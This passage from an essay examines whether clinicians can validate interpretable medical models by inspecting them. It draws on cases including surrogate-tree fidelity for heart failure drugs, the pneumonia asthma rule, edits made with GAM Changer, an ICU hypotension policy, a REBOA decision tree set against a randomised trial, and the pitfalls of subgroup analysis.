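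The ranking also depended on how the researchers grouped the variables. They recorded heart rhythm as 25 yes/no items and added up the scores, which helped place it in the top ten. Systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure were scored separately, and none reached the top ten on either list. Adding their scores together might have put blood pressure in the top ten.

When Guo and colleagues trained the network only to raise the expected reward, it recommended an average of 230 drugs per patient per day, and they rejected this policy as obviously unreasonable. They could see the problem because they had counted the drugs, which an importance list doesn't do. They were also more careful about individual prescriptions than about the lists. For a patient who died after 14 days, the model's advice differed greatly from the doctors', and they wrote that experts would need to examine whether the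 advice was reasonable.

### Surrogate trees and fidelity

A surrogate tree shows much of what an importance list omits. Its splits show thresholds, its leaves show the direction of each recommendation, and its paths show combinations of variables. Unlike the spleen tree, it only approximates the policy.

Santana and colleagues built surrogate trees for heart failure treatment after finding that their responder model did not identify who benefits from a drug. They first made a new model for each of four randomised trials. The spironolactone model estimates a patient's benefit by adding up dozens of terms, each the product of one characteristic and a coefficient. Because this sum is impractical to calculate at the bedside, the researchers then trained a decision tree to reproduce the estimated benefits. They limited the tree to three levels of questions, which allows at most eight leaves.

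The spironolactone tree splits first on diabetes. The best leaf contains patients without diabetes who have delayed electrical conduction in the heart and take no statin. The worst leaf contains patients who take tablets for diabetes and have a creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, of 71.9 millilitres per minute or less.

Fidelity is the degree to which a surrogate reproduces the model. For numerical outputs, researchers often measure it with

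R² = 1 − Σ(mᵢ − sᵢ)² / Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²

where mᵢ is the model's output for patient i, sᵢ is the surrogate's, and m̄ is the model's average output. An R² of 1 means perfect imitation. A surrogate that gave every patient the average would score 0. For recommendations, the simplest measure is the share of patients for whom the two agree.

The spironolactone tree had an R² of 0.665, so it missed about a third of the variation in the model's estimates. The tree and the model gave the same classification, high or low estimated benefit, for 78.8% of patients. If each put half of the patients in the high group, their classifications would match for about 50% by chance. The trees for the other three drugs had R² values from 0.540 to 0.642 and matched the model's classification for 77.6% to 82.3% of patients. Santana and colleagues call the spironolactone tree's fidelity relatively high and describe the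 trees as rules that clinicians could apply at the bedside.

A fair test of agreement would use patients who were not in the surrogate's training data, since a tree can overfit a model's outputs like any other data. The main text of the paper does not describe such a test. Agreement should also be compared with the rate achieved by always giving the most common recommendation. If a forest recommends vasopressin for 10% of patients, a "tree" that always recommends waiting agrees with it 90% of the time.

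A surrogate tree can have high overall fidelity but still often disagree with the forest in the cases that matter most, where following the forest would change a patient's treatment. Suppose a forest agrees with usual care for 900 of 1,000 patients and recommends a different treatment for the other 100. A surrogate that matches the forest for all of the 900 and half of the 100 has an overall fidelity of 95%, but its fidelity for the 100 is only 50%. Developers could report both numbers.

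A surrogate tree's high fidelity to its model is not evidence that the model is right. The sildenafil tree matched its model for 80.6% of patients, slightly more than the spironolactone tree did. But the sildenafil model had failed its main test, because the patients it predicted would benefit did not benefit significantly more than the others (p = 0.10).

### When the surrogate and the model disagree

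The spironolactone tree and its model agree on 78.8% of patients, so they put about one in five into different groups. Suppose the tree places a man in a leaf with high expected benefit, while the model estimates that he will gain little. His cardiologist reads the path to the leaf and finds it convincing. She will notice the conflict only if the software displays the model's recommendation beside the tree, and even then she won't learn the model's reasons.

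A surrogate tree can reverse a reader's impression of how a model uses kidney function. In the spironolactone tree, lower creatinine clearance leads to the worst leaf. Cardiologists would tend to find that reassuring, because spironolactone can raise potassium to dangerous levels when the kidneys work poorly. In the full model, however, a clearance below 30 increases the estimated benefit. That term is among the model's strongest and is the one a cardiologist would most want to question, but it does not appear in the tree. The model also has a separate term for clearance as a continuous measurement, so the tree and the model need not contradict each other for most patients. But a patient who takes tablets for diabetes and has a clearance of 25 would land in the tree's worst leaf, even though the below-30 term would raise the model's estimate of benefit.

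The sildenafil tree has a simpler problem, which is that Santana and colleagues describe it in two incompatible ways. In the main text, they put oedema (swelling from fluid) at the first split and call the tree consistent with how sildenafil works, but in the diagram's caption they put diabetes there. A clinician who checked the text's version against pharmacology might have approved a tree that differs from the one in the diagram.

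Developers could remove the mismatch by discarding the complicated model and using the surrogate tree as the policy, so that doctors could see exactly what the software computes. But the evidence for the original model would not apply to the tree. In the spironolactone trial, patients for whom the full model estimated high benefit scored 2.4 points better on a quality-of-life questionnaire with the drug than with placebo, and those for whom it estimated low benefit scored 4.8 points worse. The tree would move about a fifth of the patients from one group to the other, so the researchers would have to compare drug and placebo again in the tree's groups.

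## Faults that clinicians have found by inspecting models

The third premise of the argument for inspection is that clinicians can use their knowledge to tell right splits from wrong ones. Unless this is true, even a faithful display of the model is not useful for validation. The best evidence for it comes from the 1990s, when doctors recognised a dangerous fault in a model that had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

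### The asthma rule

Researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to reduce the cost of treating pneumonia by identifying patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models from this project, including logistic regression, a neural network and sets of learned rules. The models predicted which patients would die in hospital, using data from 14,199 adults with pneumonia at 78 American hospitals, of whom about 11% died.

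The learned rules were if-then statements, such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict death". A complete model contained 90 to 427 of them. When rules gave conflicting predictions for a patient, the program added up the strength of the rules supporting each prediction.

On one of the project's datasets, the program learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). Rich Caruana, who had worked on the original project, writes in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the team asked the doctors about the rule at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, but they thought the rule probably described the records correctly. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help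 sooner, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 8% of patients with asthma die when they get this rapid hospital care, but 20% would die at home. For other patients, the figures are 11% and 13%. Hospital records contain only the 8% and 11% rates, so a model trained on them ranks patients with asthma as the safer group to send home, even though this would raise their risk of death by 12 percentage points, compared with 2 for other patients.

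Cooper and colleagues already knew, and stated, that using the models to decide where to treat people required assuming that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The asthma rule identified a specific group for whom this assumption was probably false.

Neither Cooper and colleagues nor an earlier paper on the rule learner mentions the asthma rule, so the story comes from Caruana's later accounts. The doctors' explanation is convincing, but the researchers could not have checked it with the study's 46 variables alone, because none of them recorded admission to intensive care.

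### Why accuracy tests did not reveal the fault

The earlier paper shows that such a model could look good in testing. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues tested rule sets on 4,352 patients held out of the training data. One rule set classed 1,521 of them as low-risk, and 15 of those (1%) died, which was about the death rate the project's clinicians wanted. But all 1,521 had received hospital care, so the test could not show how many would have survived at home.

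The asthma pattern is real, so including it makes a model better at predicting deaths in hospital. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future care would want to keep it. The pattern becomes a fault only when doctors use the model to decide whom to admit. Testing on more records from the same hospitals would therefore have favoured the dangerous model, but a doctor could see the problem by reading the rule.

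The neural network was the project's most accurate model. Its AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived, was 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On the other dataset the gap was only about 0.02. The team considered the network too risky for patients because it had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected that, for example by retraining it without patients who had asthma, but they worried more that they could not tell what else needed correcting. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example that if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home.

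The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could fix this by changing one number, the weight on asthma, from negative to zero or positive.

### Further faults in the same data

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a newer kind of readable model, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions. It adds up a separate contribution from each variable and from selected pairs of variables:

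g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is death, β₀ is a baseline, fⱼ is a curve for variable j, and fᵢⱼ is a joint contribution from two variables. The function g converts a probability into log odds so the contributions can be added. With a baseline risk of 10%, a contribution of +1 raises the risk to about 23%. A doctor can read each curve separately to see where risk rises or falls.

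The model had 56 such terms and an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than a random forest (0.846) or logistic regression (0.843), so readability did not reduce accuracy on these data.

The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two similar ones that the original project had not recognised, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care, and recommended investigating before changing the model. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) later listed four such patterns: asthma, chest pain, heart disease and obstructed airways.

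The doctors in the 1990s had therefore found one of at least four suspicious patterns. The rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease for them to find, but Caruana believes that the neural network had learned those patterns too. Reading the rules showed that the neural network, trained on the same data, was probably dangerous, but did not reveal all of the network's faults.

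### What to put in place of a fault

Once clinicians find a fault, they still have to decide what the model should do instead. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduces GAM Changer, a tool that lets users redraw an additive model's curves on screen while watching the effect on its accuracy. Two physicians on the team used it to revise models of pneumonia and sepsis.

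For pneumonia, they removed the effect of asthma, so that it neither raises nor lowers the predicted risk. Wang and colleagues call this a conservative edit, because the true risk for patients with asthma may be higher than average. The right value can't be estimated from the records, because they contain no patients treated at home.

Caruana says that deleting asthma from the data before training would not solve the problem either. He does not explain why, but the reason is probably that related variables, such as wheezing, would absorb some of asthma's effect and hide it. He recommends keeping the variable so that its effect is visible, and then editing that effect.

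The pneumonia model also gave patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger. The data may have included too few such patients for a reliable estimate, or people who live that long may be unusually resilient. The physicians did not know which, but they feared depriving very old patients of care, so they raised the predicted risk to match that of slightly younger patients. The edit lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. It affected 28 patients in the sample, and the model wrongly classed two more survivors among them as deaths.

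The sepsis model used records of 26,564 children to predict who would receive treatment for sepsis. Its predicted risk dipped at temperatures between 103 and 104°F (about 39.4 to 40°C). The physician suspected that doctors had waited to see whether fever medicine would work, so some children were treated only after the period the model covered. The team flattened the dip so that the model would not understate how sick these children were.

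Another curve showed risk falling as blood pressure dropped beyond 15 points below normal for the child's age. Very low readings can indicate sepsis or a measurement error. Only 19 of the 5,000 children in the sample had readings more than 20 points below normal. The physician raised the curve anyway, preferring false alarms to missed cases.

Some of these edits are based on knowledge of the body or of how hospitals work, and others on a judgment about which mistake is worse. Wang and colleagues note that they would edit differently for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm. Both kinds of edit can be sensible, but a judgment about which mistake is worse isn't evidence that the new curve is closer to the truth.

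Knowledgeable people can also look at the same curve and make different edits. When seven data scientists tried the tool on a model of loan repayment, five thought an unexpected stretch of one curve made sense. Two of those five changed it anyway, one to keep the relationship consistent and the other to avoid penalising people without debt.

Wang and colleagues report what the physicians changed, but nobody had a complete list of the models' faults, so the faults the physicians missed can't be counted. Accuracy on old records can't show whether an edit was right, because correcting a pattern like the asthma one can make the model less accurate on those records.

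### Nineteen decisions about low blood pressure

The pneumonia and sepsis models make predictions, but in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave clinicians a treatment policy to inspect. The policy chose among four actions for hypotension (low blood pressure): no treatment, fluids, vasopressors or both. The data came from 15,653 intensive care stays in Boston, each divided into hours.

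Their method made the policy short enough to read by concentrating on situations in which doctors had made different choices:

1. An algorithm learned which patients to count as similar, giving more weight to variables that helped predict what doctors did.
2. It kept the hours in which similar patients had often received different treatments.
3. It grouped these hours into "decision regions" and, for each region, calculated which action led to the best expected result.

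This reduced 102,844 hourly records to 19 regions. A clinician could look at a chart showing each region's typical patient, what doctors had done and what the policy recommended. By comparison, the AI Clinician's table had 750 states.

Clinicians' feedback changed the policy during development. They asked for more variables, and the researchers restricted the policy to hours in which mean arterial pressure was below 65 millimetres of mercury, when patients are most likely to need treatment. Zhang and colleagues report that the policy's estimated advantage over doctors' actual decisions, measured in units of their reward, grew from 0.15 in an earlier version to 0.37 in the final one. Both figures are off-policy estimates, calculated from past records, and they may not be fully comparable because the feedback also changed which situations the policy covered.

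The researchers trained three versions of the policy. One rewarded survival, one rewarded a low death rate in the patient's current region, and one rewarded higher blood pressure. The versions mostly agreed, and many of their recommendations made clinical sense. They tended to recommend less treatment for patients with higher blood pressure, who were more stable. They favoured vasopressors, with or without fluids, in seven or eight of the 19 regions, whereas doctors had favoured them in ten. Zhang and colleagues found this plausible because recent studies suggested that intensive care units overuse fluids. That explanation fits the change only loosely, since the actions that became less common all included a vasopressor, and only some included fluids.

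In one region, patients had borderline low blood pressure but otherwise unremarkable measurements. Doctors tended to give these patients vasopressors, while two of the three versions recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues thought the doctors might be reacting mainly to the blood pressure reading, and that the more cautious advice could be reasonable.

Other recommendations were harder to accept. In two regions, the policy favoured giving both fluids and vasopressors more strongly than doctors did. Patients in one region had already received a lot of both and needed high concentrations of oxygen, so extra fluid might have entered their lungs. Patients in the other had already received high doses of vasopressors. These earlier doses seemed to limit the policy's recommendations less than they would limit a doctor's, and the researchers wanted to investigate similar cases.

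The most surprising recommendation was to give no treatment in the two regions with the most severe hypotension, where doctors were divided about what to do. Two versions of the policy recommended this, including the one rewarded for raising blood pressure, even though vasopressors are given to raise it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients may have been so ill that no treatment made much difference. Another possibility is confounding, if doctors gave more treatment to the patients whose pressure was falling fastest. Inspection revealed the surprising recommendation but did not show which explanation was right.

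The researchers searched the notes of 50 patients whose treatment had differed from the policy's recommendations for the doctors' reasons. They found general plans, such as reducing vasopressors as tolerated, but no reasons for particular decisions. They write, "We do not claim that our learned policies are correct," and present the ability to inspect the policies as their main contribution.

### What the successes have in common

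The asthma rule and the dip in sepsis risk led to definite repairs, while the doubtful hypotension recommendations led to further questions:

| Pattern in the model | Why clinicians doubted it | How care might have produced it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers the risk of death | Asthma is a serious risk factor in pneumonia | Earlier and more intensive treatment | Removal of the effect |
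| Sepsis risk dips at 103–104°F | A higher fever should not make sepsis less likely | Doctors waited for fever medicine to work | Flattening of the curve |
| Fluids and vasopressors despite high earlier doses | More of either could do harm | Doctors' reasons not recorded | A call for investigation |
| No treatment in the most severe hypotension | Very low pressure usually calls for treatment | Doctors' reasons not recorded | A call for discussion |

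In both successes, clinicians could see the fault in a variable that the hospital had recorded. If the pneumonia records had not included asthma, the model could not have learned an asthma rule for them to question, although the data would still have included patients with asthma.

The pattern also contradicted something the doctors knew with confidence, that asthma does not protect people from pneumonia. They could recognize the fault without knowing exactly how much asthma raises the risk of death. Inspection works best on faults like this, where the direction of an effect is wrong. It is harder to use medical knowledge to find faults in the hypotension policy, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately selected situations in which doctors disagree.

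Finally, someone could explain how ordinary care had produced the misleading pattern. Without that explanation, the Pittsburgh team might have taken the asthma rule for a chance result, or even a medical discovery. With it, they also knew to look for similar faults in any group of patients whom doctors treat with special urgency. In the hypotension study, even the patients' notes did not contain such an explanation.

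The form of the model also mattered, because an additive model has a separate curve for every variable it uses, so a doctor can inspect the curves one at a time. A policy tree would reveal a problem with asthma only if it split on asthma.

### Finding a fault and showing that none remains

The doctors could object to the asthma rule without reading the hundreds of other rules, but to approve the model they would have needed to know that none of those rules was dangerous. In a keynote, Caruana (2017) asked what other "bad patterns" the neural network might contain that the rule learner had missed. Clinicians can ask the same question about a readable model after they have corrected every fault they noticed.

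A clean inspection is still some evidence that a model is sound. Suppose half of all models of a certain kind have a serious fault, and clinicians catch 60% of these faults and never raise a false alarm. About 29% of the models that pass would then have a serious fault. If inspection cannot reveal half of the faults, and clinicians catch 60% of the rest, the figure rises to about 41%. How reassuring a clean inspection is therefore depends on the share of faults that inspection misses, which the pneumonia, sepsis and hypotension studies did not measure.

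Researchers could measure how well clinicians find faults by planting known ones in a model and counting how many the clinicians find. They could also estimate the total number of faults with a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one clinician finds six faults, a second working independently finds five, and three are the same, the estimated total is 6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10. Together they have found eight, so about two remain. The estimate would probably be too low, because the method assumes that all faults are equally easy to find and cannot count faults that no clinician could see.

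The Pittsburgh researchers treated inspection as a way to decide which models were safe enough to test on patients. Cooper and colleagues proposed a later randomised trial of access to the software. Zhang and colleagues also put testing on new patients after expert review and before use in practice.

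## Whether a plausible split is a correct one

Doctors could question the asthma rule because it contradicted something they knew. Most splits in a treatment tree don't contradict anything so well established, and a clinician who validates the tree by reading it has to accept the plausible ones as correct. The third premise, that clinical knowledge separates right splits from wrong ones, must therefore hold for plausible splits as well as absurd ones. A team of surgeons and engineers used clinical knowledge to judge the splits in a published tree for a disputed trauma procedure.

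### A tree for blocking the aorta

Resuscitative endovascular balloon occlusion of the aorta (REBOA) slows bleeding inside the trunk, where nobody can press on the wound. A doctor threads a balloon through an artery in the groin and inflates it in the aorta, the body's main artery. The balloon cuts off blood flow below it, which keeps the remaining blood flowing to the heart and brain until surgeons can stop the bleeding. The procedure can also injure the artery and deprive the legs and kidneys of blood.

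*Can Artificial Intelligence Improve the Appropriate Use and Decrease the Misuse of REBOA?* (Bokenkamp, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used the method behind the spleen tree to learn which patients should get REBOA. The data covered 100,615 American patients with blunt injuries from 2010 to 2019 who had arrived with a systolic pressure of 90 or less, or had needed at least four units of red blood cells within four hours. Only 803 of them had received REBOA. The researchers trained the tree on half of the patients and evaluated it on the other half, so each half had about 400 patients who had received REBOA across ten leaves.

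The tree first asks whether the patient has a pulse. Six of its leaves are easy to describe with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 (no response) to 15 (fully alert), and with pneumothorax, air trapped around a lung:

| Patient on arrival | Recommendation | Estimated 24-hour mortality as treated | Estimated mortality under the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pulse, no pneumothorax, coma score below 6, systolic pressure below 68 | REBOA | 95.9% | 87.9% |
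| The same, but systolic pressure 68 or above | No REBOA | 71.9% | 71.8% |
| No pulse, no pneumothorax, coma score 6 or above | No REBOA | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| Pulse, no obtainable pressure, coma score below 5 | REBOA | 74.0% | 68.5% |
| Pulse, no obtainable pressure, coma score 5 or above | No REBOA | 19.0% | 18.2% |
| Pulse and obtainable pressure | No REBOA | 12.3% | 12.1% |

The other four leaves contain patients with no pulse and a pneumothorax.

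The main result is an estimate that 24-hour mortality among the patients who had received REBOA would fall from 47% to 29% if doctors followed the tree. No doctors had followed it, so the researchers trained new random forests on the evaluation half to estimate each patient's risk of death with and without REBOA. They then compared the average estimated risk under the tree's recommendations with the average under the treatments the patients had actually received. When the tree recommended against REBOA for a patient who had received it, the estimate of that patient's risk without it came from patients who had not received REBOA and looked similar in the records.

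It is doubtful that the patients who received REBOA were similar to those who did not. Their median injury severity score was 34, against 21 for the rest, and the developers did not use that score to build the tree. (The paper's table captions describe the two groups as very similar, but most of the p-values beside them are below 0.001, which indicates the opposite.) Before adjustment, mortality was 47% with REBOA and 21% without it. If the forests adjusted for only part of the difference in injuries, withholding the balloon would look beneficial even if the balloon had no effect. *Resuscitative Endovascular Balloon Occlusion of The Aorta (REBOA) And Mortality*, a study of patients with severe pelvic fractures, illustrates how much adjustment can matter. Mortality was 34.3% with REBOA and 17.5% without it, but when the researchers matched the 35 treated patients with 35 similar untreated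 ones, the untreated group's mortality was 28.6%, which reduced the gap by about two-thirds.

Bokenkamp and colleagues conclude that surgeons may have overused REBOA, because following the tree lowered estimated mortality by 18 percentage points in treated patients and by only 0.8 points in untreated ones. But the dataset had 803 treated patients and 99,812 untreated ones, so these reductions amount to about 145 and 800 fewer deaths, respectively. The tree can change an untreated patient's care only by recommending REBOA. Even a surgeon who read every split correctly would not learn from them that, by the paper's estimates, more than four-fifths of the lives saved would come from using REBOA on people who had not received it, mainly those with no pulse or no obtainable pressure.

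### How the developers read the splits

Before choosing a final tree, Bokenkamp and colleagues checked the best-performing one for "clinical integrity and logic". If they found inconsistencies, they adjusted the data and repeated the process until they had a tree they accepted. Their example of an inconsistency is a variable that a surgeon could not know when deciding whether to use REBOA. Removing such a variable corrects a real fault, and finding it takes clinical knowledge. However, they acknowledge in their limitations that some of the remaining variables may not be available at the time of the decision.

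The paper does not report how many rounds of adjustment the team made or what else they changed. They kept adjusting until the tree looked sensible to them, so the fact that it looks sensible is weak evidence that it is correct.

Bokenkamp and colleagues handled the surviving splits differently depending on how familiar they were. The two leaves with the largest estimated benefit assign REBOA to patients in profound shock, and the paper describes the model as aligned with the usual indications for the procedure, "hypotensive blunt trauma patients". However, the study admitted only patients with blunt injuries who had low blood pressure or needed a lot of blood, so any leaf marked "REBOA" would have matched that description, even if its patients had been picked at random. The tree also withholds REBOA from every patient with a pulse and a measurable blood pressure, a group that includes many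 hypotensive blunt trauma patients.

Body mass index and pulse oximetry, which measures blood oxygen with a clip on the finger, did look out of place. According to the paper, these splits may come from the method used to fill in missing values, may be artefacts of the database, or may have "an underlying significance we have yet to uncover as surgeon-scientists". Both splits must belong to the branch for patients with no pulse and a pneumothorax, since no other path uses them. A pulse oximeter needs a pulse to work, so the readings in that branch probably came from another moment or from the software that filled in missing values. An artefact therefore seems much more likely than an undiscovered significance, but the splits stayed in the tree.

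The tree did not split on pelvic fracture, although surgeons often use REBOA for bleeding from a broken pelvis, and 36% of the treated patients had a pelvic fracture, compared with 9% of the others. Bokenkamp and colleagues call this interesting and take the choice of variables as a sign of how strongly each one influences the outcome. But a variable can matter even if a policy tree doesn't split on it. The matched study of pelvic fractures is too imprecise to show whether this one does. With 35 pairs, its 95% confidence interval ran from 18 percentage points lower mortality with REBOA to 29 points higher.

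So a familiar split counted in the tree's favour, an unfamiliar one might have been a discovery, and the absence of an expected one was intriguing. This way of reading would probably have accepted any tree. For example, prescribing REBOA when the coma score is low makes sense, because a low score can mean that blood loss has reduced blood flow to the brain. Withholding REBOA when the score is low would also make sense, because a low score can mean a severe head injury, which a balloon in the aorta does not treat. Since a surgeon could explain either split equally well, the explanation does not test whether the split is correct.

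The team could have made the check informative by writing down beforehand what a sound tree should contain. Doctors use REBOA for bleeding below the diaphragm, so the team might have predicted that the tree would recommend it for patients with pelvic fractures and against it for those with a torn aorta in the chest, where a balloon placed further down would raise the pressure at the tear. The tree has no pelvic split, which would then have counted as a failed prediction. Bokenkamp and colleagues describe the tree as a proof of concept that is not ready for the bedside, and they ask for more detailed data. They are less cautious in their abstract, where they write that the study shows interpretable models "can improve mortality".

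### What a randomised trial found

Jansen, Hudson and colleagues published the first randomised trial of REBOA, *Emergency Department Resuscitative Endovascular Balloon Occlusion of the Aorta in Trauma Patients* (2023), two years before the tree appeared, but Bokenkamp and colleagues do not cite it. The UK-REBOA trial enrolled 90 people with life-threatening bleeding in the trunk at 16 major trauma centres. Nearly all (97%) had blunt injuries. The researchers randomly assigned 46 patients to standard care plus REBOA and 44 to standard care alone.

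| Deaths within | REBOA and standard care | Standard care alone | Probability that REBOA raised the odds of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 11 of 46 (24%) | 2 of 44 (5%) | 99.3% |
| 24 hours | 17 of 46 (37%) | 10 of 44 (23%) | 91.8% |
| 90 days | 25 of 46 (54%) | 18 of 43 (42%) | 86.9% |

The researchers planned to enrol 120 patients but stopped early because an interim analysis crossed their threshold for harm. They put the probability of a worthwhile reduction in 90-day deaths at 3.7%. Delay is the likely reason for the harm, as the median wait among patients who went on to have a procedure to stop the bleeding was 19 minutes longer in the REBOA group.

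Few people would have predicted this from physiology. *Endovascular resuscitation*, an expert review from 2026, reports that REBOA raised blood pressure and improved survival in large-animal experiments between 2011 and 2014. Jansen and colleagues themselves call blocking the aorta "conceptually attractive". A surgeon checking a REBOA tree would therefore have relied on clinical knowledge that was reasonable but probably wrong for the patients in this trial.

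The trial is small, and its results are less certain than the percentages suggest. The 95% credible interval for the odds ratio at 90 days ran from 0.72 to 3.52, which includes a modest benefit. Patients in the REBOA group arrived with lower blood pressure (a median of 84 against 99), although adjusting for such differences did not change the conclusion. Doctors inflated the balloon in only 19 of the 46 patients assigned to it, mostly because the others improved first or the doctors could not get into the artery. *The end of balloons?*, by researchers who study REBOA in cardiac arrest and acknowledge that this may bias them, argues that such limitations may have influenced the result and that the procedure still has a future.

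Of the trial's 90 patients, 86 had a recorded blood pressure on arrival, and only about one in ten received cardiopulmonary resuscitation in the emergency department. Most would therefore have reached the leaf for patients with a pulse and an obtainable pressure, where the tree recommends no REBOA. That recommendation is consistent with the trial's result, but a rule of never using REBOA would be equally consistent, so the result is no evidence that the tree's splits are in the right places.

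The trial provides almost no evidence about the two leaves in the table that prescribe REBOA, from which much of the tree's estimated benefit comes. Patients in those leaves had an estimated 24-hour mortality of 74% and 96%, compared with 23% in the trial's standard-care group. REBOA might help patients so close to death, for whom a delay matters less, or it might not help them either. The developers' approval of the two leaves as familiar does not help decide between these possibilities.

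The two studies also define treatment with REBOA differently. Jansen and colleagues compared patients by the treatment they were assigned. Bokenkamp and colleagues identified treated patients from codes for a completed procedure, so a patient who died while a doctor was still trying to reach the artery would probably count as untreated. A surgeon who follows the tree can decide only to attempt REBOA, and in the trial more than half of the patients assigned to it never had a balloon inflated.

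### Agreement with practice and being right

A split that agrees with current practice may be right or wrong about treatment, and so may one that disagrees, which gives four possibilities. Two of the examples below come from the history of aspirin after a transient ischaemic attack, or mini-stroke. According to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*, a 1978 trial of 585 patients, only 179 of them women, suggested that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women. The FDA then approved aspirin after a mini-stroke for men only, and did not add women until 1998. Later research did not confirm this difference between the sexes.

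| | Right about treatment | Wrong about treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with practice | Give tranexamic acid to bleeding patients within three hours of injury | In 1985, withhold aspirin from women after a mini-stroke |
| Disagrees with practice | In 1985, give aspirin to women after a mini-stroke | Withhold aspirin after a heart attack from people born under Libra or Gemini |

A clinician can judge whether a split is plausible by comparing it with practice, but to validate it she needs to know whether it is correct.

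When a split matches common practice, a clinician cannot tell by inspecting it whether it is correct. A neurologist in 1985 who read a tree with the split "female: no aspirin" would have recognised it from the drug's label and her colleagues' habits. A model trained to imitate doctors would have learned that split. A model trained on outcomes might have learned it too, for example if the few women who received aspirin despite the custom were at unusually high risk of a stroke. The more widespread a mistaken custom is, the more data a model has to learn it from, and the more clinicians will approve of the result.

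Inspection sometimes works in the bottom row. Anyone can reject the star-sign split, because a person's birthday does not change how aspirin affects the blood. This knowledge comes from outside prescribing practice, as did the doctors' knowledge that asthma does not protect people with pneumonia. When clinicians can compare a split only with existing practice, they cannot tell a real discovery from an error. The 1985 neurologist would have had the same reason to distrust a tree that correctly gave aspirin to women as a tree that was wrong.

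Mistakes in the two rows also have different consequences. Approving a mistaken custom leaves patients no worse off than before, though the software may make the custom harder to change. Rejecting a discovery means losing the improvement the model was meant to provide. A hospital that adopted only the splits its clinicians already agreed with would mostly make its existing care more uniform.

Trauma specialists disagree about what good practice is for REBOA. *ESTES recommendations for the treatment of polytrauma*, a European consensus from 2025, lists the use of REBOA for temporary control of bleeding among its few disputed statements and reports strong disagreement on the panel after the British trial. Two surgeons from that panel could inspect the same leaf and disagree even about whether it matches good practice.

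### Each leaf as a subgroup claim

A leaf marked "REBOA" beside one marked "no REBOA" implies that the balloon helps one group of patients and not another. Medical statisticians have studied such claims for decades because they often appear in reports of randomised trials. Those trials avoid confounding, so false claims from them show what can go wrong even when the treatment comparison itself is sound.

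The star-sign split comes from ISIS-2, a trial that randomly assigned more than 17,000 people with a suspected heart attack to aspirin or placebo for a month. Aspirin clearly worked. Of the 8,587 patients assigned to aspirin, 804 died of vascular causes, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 assigned to placebo. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) explains that the investigators then divided the patients by astrological sign to show that subgroup results are unreliable. They combined the signs with the least promising results, which were Libra and Gemini. Among people born under those two signs, 150 died with aspirin and 147 with placebo. Among everyone else, 654 died with aspirin and 869 with placebo.

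An algorithm that trains a policy tree searches for groups in much the same way, but more thoroughly. There are 2,047 ways to divide twelve signs into two groups, and a program can try them all in an instant. If the two arms were the same size within each sign, a policy tree trained on these death counts would withhold aspirin from Libras and Geminis, because 150 of them died with aspirin and 147 without it. A standard test of whether aspirin's effect differed between Libras and Geminis and the other patients would give a p-value of about 0.02, which many journals would accept as significant, if the test ignored how the investigators had chosen the groups.

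Readers laugh at this result because it splits patients by astrological sign. If the same numbers had come from patients with and without diabetes, a cardiologist could have suggested that diabetes changes how platelets respond to aspirin, and the split would have seemed plausible. Peto warns that researchers often report subgroup results with no better statistical support than the astrological ones, and that doctors believe them.

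Plausible subgroup claims often fail when retested. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* (Bath, Howard and Hacke, 2025) describes five acute stroke treatments that showed no overall benefit in a first trial but seemed to help one group of patients. Researchers then ran a second trial of each treatment in that group. Four of these trials found no significant benefit, and the fifth was stopped early for futility and never published.

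The most instructive case is glyceryl trinitrate, a drug that widens blood vessels, because researchers had so many good reasons to expect early treatment to help stroke patients. The drug supplies nitric oxide, which helps regulate blood vessels and is low after a stroke. Animal studies had found a benefit from very early treatment. In the first trial, the 271 patients treated within six hours had about half the odds of a poor outcome (odds ratio 0.51). The investigators had defined that subgroup in advance, and the test for a difference in effect was significant (p = 0.031). A small ambulance trial and a pooled analysis of five trials also suggested a benefit. Then a trial of 1,149 patients treated in ambulances found no benefit, with an odds ratio of 1.25 for a poor outcome. Bath and colleagues think the main weakness was that the first trial had tested 15 subgroups. With 15 independent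 tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%.

Bath and colleagues chose these five cases as examples, so the cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate. A disappointing second trial also doesn't always mean that the subgroup claim was false. One of the five cases concerned surgery for bleeding near the surface of the brain. When Bath and colleagues combined both trials for such patients, the result favoured surgery with borderline significance. But they know of no individual stroke trial in which pursuing a subgroup in this way succeeded.

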